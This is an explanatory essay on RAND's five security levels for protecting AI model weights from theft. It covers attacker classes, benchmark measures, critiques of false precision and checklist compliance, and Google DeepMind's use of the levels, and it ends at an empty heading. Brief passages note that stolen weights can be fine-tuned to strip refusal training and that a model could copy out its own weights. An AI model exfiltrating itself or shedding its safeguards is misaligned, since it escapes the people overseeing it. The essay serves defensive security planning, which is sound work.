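# AI security levels as a shared vocabulary and planning benchmark, not a certification

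## What the five security levels are and what critics object to

AI security levels are grades for how well an organization protects an AI model against theft. The best-known scale has five levels, SL1 to SL5, and comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report published by the nonprofit research organization RAND. The report ties each level to a class of attacker, from a hobbyist with a few days to spare up to a leading state working on its top priority. Google DeepMind has since cited the levels in its safety policy, and a group of researchers has drafted a standard for SL5.

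Critics object that numbered levels imply more precision than anyone has, and that companies will work through RAND's list of measures without becoming much harder to steal from. Supporters reply that the levels give people a common language, a way to schedule work that takes a long time, and a guide for spending. They say nobody should treat a level as a pass-fail certificate.

### Model weights and what a thief gains

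A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. In a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, they determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) described them as "massive matrices" that companies mostly keep inside those data centers, though some copies were still on researchers' own laptops.

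Training a model takes a lot of money, data and specialist knowledge, and stealing one avoids all of that. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first author, discussed these costs in the podcast episode *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Estimates at the time put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Running a trained model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process.

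The thief also escapes the developer's controls. A company can watch for abuse when customers use the model through its servers, but not once the model runs on someone else's machines. A little further training can also undo the training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. Nevo said that once the weights are stolen, there is "almost nothing to stop an actor" from misusing the model. Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models comes out. Nevo thought a model's age matters for economic competition between countries but hardly matters for misuse, because a model that can help someone do serious harm can still do so after newer models come out.

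RAND cited press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral in counting at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day was permanently leaked.

The report also focuses on weights for a practical reason. A model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take elsewhere. But a leading model's weights take up terabytes, so defenders have some chance of noticing or blocking the transfer.

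### Five classes of attacker, five levels

Nevo and colleagues sort attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. Each security level is defined against the attacker class with the same number. The last column gives each level's definition without its opening words, "A system that".

| Attacker class | People, time and access | Budget, up to | Security level |
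|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, no prior access or infrastructure | $1,000 | SL1: "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, personal tools, no prior access | $10,000 | SL2: "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts", from attackers who mount "moderate-effort or nontargeted attacks" |
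| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, major attack infrastructure; or an insider with far fewer means but real access | $1 million | SL3: "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | $10 million | SL4: "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
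| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, state infrastructure built over decades | $1 billion | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations", where the operators are "the top cyber-capable institutions" |

The figures are rough upper limits, and the class names are only examples of who might fall into each class. Budgets grow tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold at the other two steps. Both sets of definitions remain current, since *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND report on protecting research know-how, reprinted them.

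Insiders are in the middle of the scale, alongside criminal gangs. Nevo used a calculation to explain to Rodriguez and Harris why insiders worry security staff so much. Suppose a company lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak them. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, which leaves about a 64 percent chance of at least one leak.

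The definitions of the security levels are hedged. The first four use the word "likely", and those of SL2, SL4 and SL5 include "most", which allows for some attacks that succeed. SL5 has the weakest wording, because it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system stops most such attacks. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

Other descriptions of SL5 tend to omit such qualifications. The RAND report itself, a few pages before the full definition, describes an SL5 system as "protected from top-priority operations", with no hedge. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, write "could plausibly thwart", which drops both "be claimed" and "most". In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk to AI security specialists, Lahav and Nevo described SL5 as what a lab would need "to be secure against China".

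### A goal and a list

Each level has two parts, and much of the argument depends on which one people mean. The first is the definition above, which describes an outcome (these attackers fail). The second is what RAND calls a benchmark system, a list of concrete measures that its experts judged to be roughly the minimum needed for that outcome. Lahav and Nevo count 167 measures across the five levels.

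Nevo and colleagues chose the defenses for each level by examining 38 methods of attack. Experts helped them score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. A defense against a method then entered the list at the lowest level where the matching attackers scored above 1. In a side-channel attack, for example, a spy reads secrets from a machine's physical by-products, such as its electromagnetic emissions or its use of electricity. These attacks scored 1 for the first three classes, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, so protection against the simplest emission attacks appears in the SL4 list and more advanced countermeasures appear at SL5. They then adjusted the lists through further rounds of consultation, partly to make sure that defenses overlap. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight.

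A company could put every listed measure in place and still lose its weights through a forgotten copy, or skip several measures and stop the same attackers with a different design. Because the list estimates a minimum, falling far short of it is good evidence that a company is exposed, but completing it is much weaker evidence that the company is safe.

In a footnote, Google DeepMind explicitly aligns itself with RAND's "security goals and principles" but sets the benchmarks aside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of company policies, quotes the passage in full.

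### False precision

Each security level uses one number to summarize several things that vary separately: an attacker's money, skill, patience and access, and dozens of defensive measures of uneven quality. The number is therefore less of a measurement than it looks, and RAND knew it was simplifying when it put all of these on one scale. SL3, for example, covers both a criminal gang outside the company and a disgruntled employee inside it, but the defenses against the two only partly overlap. A company that could hold off the gang but not the employee has no accurate place on the scale.

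"Likely" is not given a number either, and the definitions don't specify how many attacks a system must survive. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4-class operations a year. A system that defeats 95 percent of them surely defeats "most". But if ten such operations target it and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance of losing the weights. The same system, at the same security level, would be fairly safe if one agency tried once but in serious trouble if several kept trying.

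The evidence behind the levels is coarse. Each feasibility score covers a 20-percentage-point range of probability. RAND's experts also disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 list was sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Experience does little to settle the matter because state hackers often stay undetected for years, so a company with no known theft may have good security or may not have discovered a theft yet.

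A system's security level can also become outdated. The attacker classes are defined by number of people and budget, but what a person with $1,000 can do changes with the tools available. Thiergart noted in May 2025 that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. As amateurs gain such help, a system that met SL2 in 2024 may no longer meet it, even if the system itself hasn't changed.

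People still assign levels to labs. In that talk Thiergart placed most leading labs "somewhere around just finishing SL2" and moving into SL3. She added that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. People who repeat the estimate will probably omit that caveat.

### Checklist compliance

The second objection, which Nevo and colleagues raised themselves, is that an overly prescriptive framework may "redirect attention" from an organization's own needs toward a fixed set of requirements.

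The problem is worse than simple distraction because executives, customers and regulators can count completed measures but cannot see how hard the weights would be to steal. A security chief with a limited budget therefore has an incentive to fund the next item on the list ahead of an unlisted weakness that worries the engineers more. Attackers can also read the list, which RAND published, and look for what it omits. Some items also permit compliance in name only. An "insider threat program" can be a skilled team with authority to act, or a policy document and an annual training video.

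This matters more for security than for, say, an energy-efficiency rating, because a single gap can be enough for an attacker. RAND stresses that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. A company with 95 percent of the measures in place may score well and still leave attackers an open route to the weights.

Answering either objection makes the other worse. Making a level exact would mean fixing its requirements and testing for them, which would give companies still more reason to do only what is on the list. Defining a level purely by its outcome would avoid the list, but then nobody could verify that a company meets it. Since no redrafting of the levels answers both objections, their defenders have mostly argued about how people should use them.

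### Three claims in the levels' defense

The security levels are meant to give AI developers and policymakers a common language. The RAND report disclaims any intention to set "a complete standard" or "a compliance regime". Lahav and Nevo gave the example of an official with no technical training who could tell a lab that it is at level 3, secure against criminals but not states, and that the government would like it to reach level 5.

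Researchers use the terms in a similar way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents a scheme for moving from SL3 to SL4 by making a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Anyone who knows the scale can tell from the two labels which attackers the scheme is meant to counter. The official's statement, "You are now at" level 3, is instead a finding about a particular company, and somebody must have made that finding.

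The second claim is about lead time, the gap between starting work on a security measure and having it in operation. Nevo and colleagues estimated that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take about five years to develop and deploy. A company that waits until the danger is obvious will be late. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organizations that may one day need the upper levels to begin early on shielded buildings and staff vetting. They say this "preserves optionality", meaning that the slow parts will be ready if the organization later decides it needs the level.

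The third claim is that the levels can guide investment. A lab that knows which attackers it fears can look up roughly what stopping them would involve, compare that with what it has, and spend on the difference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning that it describes what protection against a given adversary would require and leaves each organization to decide whether that protection is worth the price. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo describes the levels as "definitions and terminology" but goes further by making the top one the goal of a proposed national program.

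### What each use demands

Security levels work as a vocabulary only if people roughly agree on what they mean. They need to agree on the attacker, on whether a level refers to the goal or the list, and on what is being protected. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale from weights to research know-how, they had to split it into "WSL" and "ISL" levels, because a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on one and level 2 on the other. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are another set of numbers with their own security standards, and they do not correspond to RAND's. Loose qualifiers also weaken a shared term. Google DeepMind uses the phrase "generally aligned with" a RAND level, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls vague.

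A plan needs a target and dates. It doesn't require anyone to certify that the target has been met, and planners can revise a target that turns out to be somewhat wrong. Without dates, though, a level doesn't commit anyone to start work. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, complained that Google DeepMind's policy attached RAND levels to dangerous capabilities but gave no details that would make the plans credible. Investment plans also need cost estimates, and when Lahav and Nevo spoke, Lahav said that only preliminary work existed on what SL3, SL4 or SL5 would cost a lab.

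A certificate also needs requirements that someone can test, an assessor with enough access to test them, and consequences for failing. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, includes all three: government standards, independent examiners inside the companies, and penalties. RAND's levels have no assessor or penalties. Their outcome definitions can't be tested directly either, since no examiner can hire 1,000 elite specialists and spend a billion dollars over several years to test whether a lab meets SL5. The lists of measures are easier to check, but critics point out that passing would show that the measures exist and only suggest that attackers would fail.

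These demands arise from how people use a level, regardless of its intended purpose. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, December 2026) reported that assessments had placed two companies below the "required" RAND level 3. RAND had offered level 3 as a description. Anyone who uses it as a pass mark has to be able to say what the requirements are, who checked them and what that person was allowed to see.

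## The 2024 RAND report: what its authors said the levels were for

RAND states in several places in its report that the levels are not a pass mark. The report also has long lists of "minimum requirements" that an auditor could use, with figures for how quickly staff should install software updates and how many people may handle the weights. The disclaimers and the lists came out of the same process, which began with interviews.

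### How interviews became five lists

The levels rest mainly on expert opinion. RAND's methods chapter lists 32 interviewees (the conclusion gives 31): six government national-security staff who specialize in information security, six prominent people from the security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies (the ones building the most capable models), four independent AI experts who used to work at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. Of the 32, 18 worked, or had worked, at the kind of company the levels describe. They knew how labs handle model weights and how strict security would burden their colleagues. The interviewers also asked which measures each expert would most advocate after weighing the security benefits against drawbacks such as lost productivity. The lists therefore probably reflect what companies could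 tolerate as well as what would prevent theft.

The authors worked in four steps, beginning with the five classes of attacker, which they describe as thresholds along a continuum. Next they collected ways to steal model weights. They included a method if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public. They listed 38 methods in nine groups, from password guessing to a military takeover.

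The feasibility scores, from 1 to 5, came next. Experts gave estimates, commented on draft scores, and sometimes argued about them in person at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and the authors encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong. Because some experts replied with ranges or remarks instead of single numbers, the authors couldn't calculate a true average. They call the result a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. They disregarded an expert's view only where known cases directly contradicted it, for example if the expert called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

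Each score is the rough chance that a single operation could make the method work against an average tech company with ordinary defenses, about what SL1 describes. A method works if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to take the risk. Where a class contains very different attackers, the score is for whichever of them is best at that method. Bribery, for instance, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. The 4 for OC3 estimates how the most capable briber among gangs and insiders would fare against a fairly ordinary company, so it doesn't measure the risk to a well-defended lab.

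Last, the authors assigned each defense to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. By that rule, defenses against bribery should start at SL3, which is where the first insider threat program appears.

A score of 1 covers any chance of success up to 20 percent, so that cutoff can leave a method unaddressed at some level even if attackers of that class have, say, a 15 percent chance of succeeding with it. A lab might reasonably accept that risk from one attacker, but if ten try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80 percent (1 − 0.85^10). Success here is still only a step toward the weights, and later consultation may have caught some of the gaps. Even so, somebody decided how much risk to leave out, and the finished list doesn't show that decision.

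Besides applying the rule, the authors considered how measures interact and where a system needs backups, and they looked for "reasonable compromises" when experts disagreed. They describe this as general engagement with feedback, not a strict formula. The line between an SL3 measure and an SL4 measure is therefore partly negotiated, and another team could follow the same four steps and produce different lists. This is no reason to discard the lists, since plenty of good security guidance comes from practitioners arguing with each other.

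Even some of the totals are imprecise. In the main text, RAND counts eight methods that are likely infeasible for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for the top two. In a figure near the front, it says states can use "about a dozen" methods that nonstate attackers can't.

### Why the authors wanted levels

Security guidance had been moving away from fixed levels when the report came out. General frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), increasingly leave each organization to set its own requirements. This works well for a company that is mostly protecting its own money. But RAND worried that two organizations could use such a framework and still reach "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to stop the same attacker. When a theft could harm people outside the company, one security team's unusual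 view of the threat could affect them too.

Narrower frameworks instead prescribe specific measures. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, can do this because the products it covers have a lot in common. Prescribing specific measures risks encouraging checklist compliance. But if a framework is too flexible, people can follow it and still build something insecure.

The authors say that their benchmarks "fall closer to the prescriptive approach". Supporters who describe the levels as only a vocabulary tend to leave this out. The one-sentence definitions of the levels would have been enough for a vocabulary. The authors added lists because they wanted a security team to know what to do next, and they accepted some of the risk of checklist compliance in exchange.

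The authors also wrote for AI companies and policymakers. Several companies had recently published policies that tied a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it would need. These policies often named the attackers that a model should be safe from, but they had no concrete plans for the security measures. RAND offered the companies "a rough blueprint" to consider as they developed their policies. The authors wanted policymakers to be able to discuss these plans with companies, "whether through regulation or voluntary commitments". So from the start, they expected people to use the levels in connection with commitments and rules, where someone will eventually ask whether a company has complied.

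The summary describes a need for a "shared language between AI developers and policymakers", based on the same technical definitions. It also declines to say which level anyone should reach, since that depends on what a model can do, whether its capabilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can get similar capabilities elsewhere. RAND (2024) mentions a lively debate over whether some models need securing at all, but doesn't take a side. Anyone who calls a level "required" therefore needs a source other than RAND's report for that requirement.

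The advice in the report's summary fits this reading. The summary lists eight urgent priorities for frontier AI companies, most of which the authors think are feasible within about a year. None is phrased as reaching a level, and the eight don't all come from a single level's list. Insider threat programs first appear at SL3, while confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data during processing, first appears at SL4.

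### The disclaimer

RAND explained the levels' purpose most fully just before listing the benchmarks for each one. The benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and they "should inform security teams' decisions rather than supersede them". RAND expected to correct the lists over time and invited discussion of what belonged at each level. It also warned that judging which real systems meet the requirements is difficult and even controversial, because circumstances differ, experts disagree and the field keeps changing.

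When the authors borrow measures from government standards, they don't require the assessment, certification or accreditation that goes with them. The SL3 list includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a set of rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. It also includes measures the authors expected in the top level of the Defense Department's certification for contractors, which was still unfinished in 2024. That certification involves a compliance assessment, but the authors specify that they are borrowing only the measures. At SL4, a company needs controls equivalent to those in FedRAMP High, a set of federal requirements for cloud services, but not necessarily the certification. At SL5, it should protect its weights as well as the government protects top-secret compartmented information, but it doesn't need the government's accreditation.

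*Securing AI Model Weights* describes the levels as "a rough tool for calibrating" the relationship between the measures a company has and the results it can expect. A lab that stores its weights only on encrypted servers, trains its staff every year and hires outside testers is using SL2 measures, so it shouldn't expect them to hold off an intelligence agency. If the same lab claims it can keep states out, an official can look up SL4 and ask about the hardware limits on outgoing data. The lab and the official can use the levels this way without a certificate, as long as the lists of measures are broadly right.

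### Requirements, minimums and layers

Other passages make the lists look like the standard that the authors say they didn't write. Each list gives what RAND estimates to be "the minimum requirements of a system that conforms to the goals" of its level. "Requirements" and "conforms" are words from certification. Every list from SL2 up also opens by stating that the organization has implemented all the controls from the levels below. Suppose a lab has isolated its weights, posted armed guards and built every layer of defense in the SL5 list, but leaves office computers unlocked for an hour. Screen locks are an SL1 control, so on a literal reading the lab has not reached SL1 or any level above it. An inspector might have to apply the lists this way, though no sensible security team would.

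Honeypots are a harder case. These are traps, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, that set off an alarm when an intruder opens them. They are on the SL3 list and, because the lists are cumulative, also on those for SL4 and SL5. The authors also note that many experts think honeypots are ineffective. A security chief who agrees with those experts can either spend money on a measure she expects to fail or leave it out and fall short of the "minimum". The disclaimer allows her to leave it out, but a customer or regulator comparing her lab with the list may still count the omission against it.

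Some entries give exact numbers. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. The security team should have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is larger. These numbers give managers a starting point. They are also easy to audit and to satisfy on paper, for instance by moving some IT staff onto the security team's organization chart.

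The requirement for two, four and eight independent layers of security at the top three levels looks the most like engineering. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had completely defeated all the others. The authors want more layers at higher levels because stronger attackers have more zero-days (flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about) and can use them to break through a layer without warning. This explains why the number of layers should rise with each level, but not why it should double.

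Much depends on the word "independent". If each layer has an even chance of stopping an attacker, two independent layers would stop 75 percent of attempts, four about 94 percent, and eight 99.6 percent. Stopping 99.6 percent of top-priority state operations would be extraordinary, yet the definition of SL5 is the most cautious of the five. Either the authors expect such attackers to beat a typical layer far more than half the time, or they doubt that a company can build eight layers with no weakness in common. Either view would be reasonable. A bribed administrator may have access to several layers, and one supplier's faulty chip may be in all of them. An inspector would need much longer to find out whether eight layers would fail together than to count them.

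RAND says reviewers should test each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system's security. As early as SL2, an accredited outside organization has to review the system and try to break in before anyone considers it secure. These sensible practices are also pass-fail tests. The report's conclusion adds that the levels allow organizations to "concretely assess whether they roughly meet the threshold" of a level. A company that gets a good result from such an assessment will want to publish it.

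The combination was deliberate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated it in their 2026 report on research know-how, which shares two authors with the earlier report. They again said that their lists were not a complete standard and described them as estimated minimum requirements, with each level building on the last. They present the framework as a description of what an organization would probably need if it "wishes to—or is expected to" protect something from a given attacker. The words "is expected to" allow for a government or a customer to set the target. The authors evidently think that lists can be specific enough to use without becoming rules. Whether they're right depends on how the people who set expectations use the lists.

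### Where the experts disagreed

Expert support for the five levels weakens toward the top. RAND's experts largely agreed on the lists of measures for SL1 and SL2, which are mostly standard good practice. At SL3 they argued about details, such as whether the level should be a little stricter or looser, or whether to add or remove a few measures. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about the basic idea.

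A "center of mass" is a poor summary of a split like this. If some experts think the SL3 measures are enough against everyone and others think nothing can stop OC5, a list that falls between those views may reflect neither. It could still be the best guide available, but a company that spent an enormous amount to complete the SL5 list would have taken measures that the first group considered unnecessary and the second thought would fail against OC5.

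The feasibility scores show the same pattern. Experts agreed much more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what states can do. They also agreed more about ordinary hacking than about spying on equipment, breaking into buildings, tampering with suppliers or recruiting employees, which are the methods state agencies are best known for. For attacks specific to AI systems, most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible they were.

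Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The SL3 limits of 100, 50 and 20 don't settle that dispute, though a reader could easily think they do. Experts disagreed just as strongly about capping how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Supporters called a cap an incredibly useful defense that needn't interfere with legitimate work, while opponents said it wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use. The SL4 list includes such a cap, enforced in hardware, with 5 percent of the size of the weights per year as an example.

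The experts agreed more about which measures belonged in each list than about which ones contribute most to security. A company therefore can't learn much about its protection by counting the measures it has completed. With 90 percent of a level's measures in place, it might have most of that level's protection or very little of it. The experts did agree overwhelmingly on the value of sound basic infrastructure and the promise of confidential computing, which was not yet ready for production use in mid-2024.

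Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a more structured method for their follow-up. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The experts gave yes-or-no judgments on whether each attack was feasible and whether defenders could counter it. The researchers combined these judgments into five-point scores, then calculated "gap scores" comparing the attackers' perceived ability with the perceived strength of the defenses. The researchers took a large gap as a sign that a level was too weak or too strong, and adjusted their lists accordingly.

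This is an improvement because it lets the authors notice when a list is out of line with what their own experts believe, though it can't show whether the experts are right. The new scores may also mean something different from the old ones. In 2024, a 3 meant a 40 to 60 percent chance that an attack would succeed, while a score built from yes-or-no votes reflects how many experts thought the attack feasible. Ten experts who all think an attack has a modest but real chance of success might all vote yes and produce a high score. Someone comparing the two reports could mistake this difference in scoring for a change in the threat.

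### Ten attempts on the same weights

The definitions don't specify a number of attempts, and better lists would not make up for that. RAND's authors knew that the number matters. They explain that each feasibility score is for a single operation and that the chance of at least one success goes up when many operations are likely.

The effect is large. The table shows how often a system would escape theft entirely if attempts succeed or fail independently of one another.

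| Chance of stopping one attempt | Chance of stopping all 10 | Chance of stopping all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A system that stops 90 percent of attempts (the first row) has only about a 35 percent chance of getting through ten attempts without a theft, since 0.9 to the power of 10 is about 0.35. For a system that stops 99 percent (the third row), the chance is about 90 percent. Both systems "can likely thwart" an attack and stop "most" attacks, so both fit the wording of SL4, even though only the second is likely to protect the weights through ten attempts.

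Real attempts aren't fully independent. If ten teams all relied on the same flaw, they would all succeed or all fail, and the 90 percent system would have a 90 percent chance of surviving instead of 35. Attackers who learn from each failure would lower that chance, while defenders who catch the first attempt and fix the weakness would raise it. A definition could account for this by naming a period and an acceptable risk, such as a 90 percent chance of losing nothing to OC4 attackers in two years, but it would need evidence to support that number. The feasibility scores are coarse and describe single steps against ordinary companies, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Nobody could have defended such a number in 2024, which is a good reason for the authors to have written "likely" instead.

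The disclaimer clarifies how to use the lists of measures, but it does less to fix the imprecision of "likely" in the definitions. Under it, a security team can skip the honeypots or replace a measure with a better one and still aim for SL3, and a regulator can't claim that RAND meant the list as law. Google DeepMind, for example, adopted RAND's goals without the measures, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records. But a company that sets the lists aside still has to rely on the definitions, and calling the levels a rough tool warns readers to expect some error without telling them how much. Two labs could both describe themselves as SL4, in good faith and within RAND's wording, while one faced a 10 percent chance of losing its weights over ten attempts and the other a 65 percent chance.

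## Google DeepMind's safety framework: levels as a common language

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses RAND's scale to recommend how well developers should guard their most dangerous models. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes several "critical capability levels", points at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, and pairs each with a security level. Because the pairings use RAND's terms, outsiders can dispute them.

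Google began recommending a level for each capability in version 2.0, in February 2025. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it raised three of its five recommendations from level 2 to its own level, "2+". That version was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The table compares it with version 3.0, as excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

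| What the model can do | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2 | 2+ |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe harm | 2 | 2+ |
| Manipulate beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm | 2 | 2+ |
| Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 | 3 |
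| Fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4, for the whole field | 4, for the whole field |

Google doesn't recommend level 5 for anything.

### Why Google chose these levels

RAND declined to say which level anyone should reach, so the pairings are Google's own judgment. For each one, Google weighs the harm a theft could do against the drawbacks of stronger security, mainly slower innovation.

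For weapons, the company expects a theft to be very damaging because some of these weapons are so hard to defend against. But it argues that the people who would gain most from such a model have limited resources and are unlikely to be as good at stealing it as an OC3 group. This assumes that the thief and the weapon-maker are the same person. A criminal gang could steal the weights to sell them, or an angry employee could post them online, where someone with no hacking skill could download them. Google mentions leaks in the same passage but doesn't consider how they affect its argument.

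On cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but it still recommends a security level that isn't meant to stop states. It expects defenders to automate too and society to adapt, which would make higher security not worthwhile. Nevo is less hopeful, arguing that attackers can adopt new AI tools quickly, while defenders have to evaluate them, get approvals and coordinate before installing anything on a critical system. If he's right, the period just after a theft would be the most dangerous, and it's the period Google's reasoning addresses least well.

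Google calls its work on manipulation exploratory. It expects the harm to build up more slowly and thinks societies can defend themselves in other ways, so it sees little reason for expensive security.

Level 3 first applies to models that can speed up AI research. Someone who stole such a model could use it to build stronger ones, and the company thinks the damage to society's ability to govern AI might last. It doesn't set a higher level because it expects the speed-up to come from many models built into a lab's daily work, so a thief with only the weights would get only part of the benefit. Google's own models may still be some way from that threshold. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" among its findings.

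A model that could replace whole research teams is the one case where Google accepts "substantial innovation costs". A thief with enough computing power might use it to reach far more dangerous capabilities quickly. Google therefore recommends level 4, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. Guarding one lab's model achieves little if a thief can take an equally capable one from another lab. It's less clear what Google would do if its competitors refused. It attaches a milder form of the same condition to all its other recommendations, saying they will be of "limited social utility" unless everyone follows them.

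Google may also decide on specific measures only when a model reaches the threshold, although it sets an earlier alert to give some warning. Waiting is sensible for measures a security team can install in weeks, but much less so at level 4, where some of the work involves buildings and hardware.

### An objection in one sentence

Version 2.0 recommended security level 2 (SL2) for a model that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Nevo objected that this would protect the model against opportunistic professionals "but not cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Because Google had used RAND's scale, he could make the objection in one sentence, and readers can quickly check it against the definitions of SL2 and SL3 without knowing anything about Google's systems.

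Nevo overstated the role of level 2 when he called it DeepMind's "plan for securing" such models. In its post on version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) described the recommendations as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and said that some of its own practices might exceed them. Nevo showed that this minimum was low, which is a fair complaint about advice to an industry, but that isn't evidence of how well Google guards its own weights.

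Google raised the recommendation fourteen months after version 2.0. The change log says this was "to protect against non-state actors and insider threats", almost exactly the groups Nevo had said were missing. Google doesn't credit him, and others inside and outside the company may have raised the same point. But the criticism and the revision use the same terms, so an outsider can see that the revision addresses the criticism.

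### How much is a plus worth?

Google defines level 2+ as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These measures include a dedicated insider-risk team, checks of training data for tampering, test attacks that imitate well-resourced adversaries, and staff who hunt for intruders and respond to incidents around the clock.

RAND's scale already has a level for those attackers, SL3, which makes 2+ hard to place. Levels 2+ and 3 look like the same level when judged by the attackers they are meant for. They differ only in their measures. A Google footnote says level 3 may add protections that stop any one person from getting access alone, harden the infrastructure and prevent data from leaving. Google therefore uses a short list of its own to distinguish the two levels, although it had set RAND's lists aside.

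A more charitable reading is that Google says the extra measures at 2+ are "designed to address risks from" these attackers, and a measure can address a risk without being likely to stop the attacker. On that reading, 2+ would make a criminal syndicate's work harder, and 3 would probably stop the syndicate. That distinction would be useful, but Google doesn't draw it, so someone who sees "2+" on a model can't tell whether a syndicate would probably get the weights.

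Security may also have changed less than the new label implies. Google lists background checks among the extra measures of level 2+, but elsewhere in the framework calls them a baseline control. If the company was already doing much of what 2+ involves, the revision brought its advice closer to its practice without making any model weights safer. Google also now justifies its higher recommendation for weapons partly by claiming that the likely weapon-makers are less able to steal weights than an OC3 group, which is odd because that is an argument for staying at level 2.

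RAND wrote the levels with human thieves in mind, but Google also applies them to unauthorized changes to a model. It notes that the same security helps against a model that copies out its own weights. Such a model would have no budget or recruits in RAND's sense, and it would already be running on the lab's machines. Google concedes in a footnote that RAND didn't design the framework for Google's AI-research category, and says it uses the levels because they are the most useful reference available.

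### Criticizing a company that names no level

Nevo wrote that version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, made no commitment to "any concrete security measures, benchmarks, or processes", even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. METR compared the same version with other policies in December 2025.

Nevo is right about benchmarks, but the rest of his complaint is too sweeping. In the passages METR quotes, OpenAI requires six groups of practices for models that reach its "High" capability threshold: threat modeling, layered defenses, access management, secure development and suppliers, day-to-day security operations, and auditing. Nevo might reply that these headings are not concrete, and requiring an audit is a weak commitment if nobody knows its scope. But requiring audits still commits OpenAI to some kind of process.

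The quoted OpenAI passages don't give a RAND level or say which attackers the practices should stop. If a critic asks whether OpenAI manages access, the company can truthfully say yes, but the passages set no target that a critic could fault for leaving out criminal gangs. This approach has the advantage of not putting a number on protection that nobody can measure well, and it spares OpenAI the kind of criticism Google received.

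### How other developers describe their security

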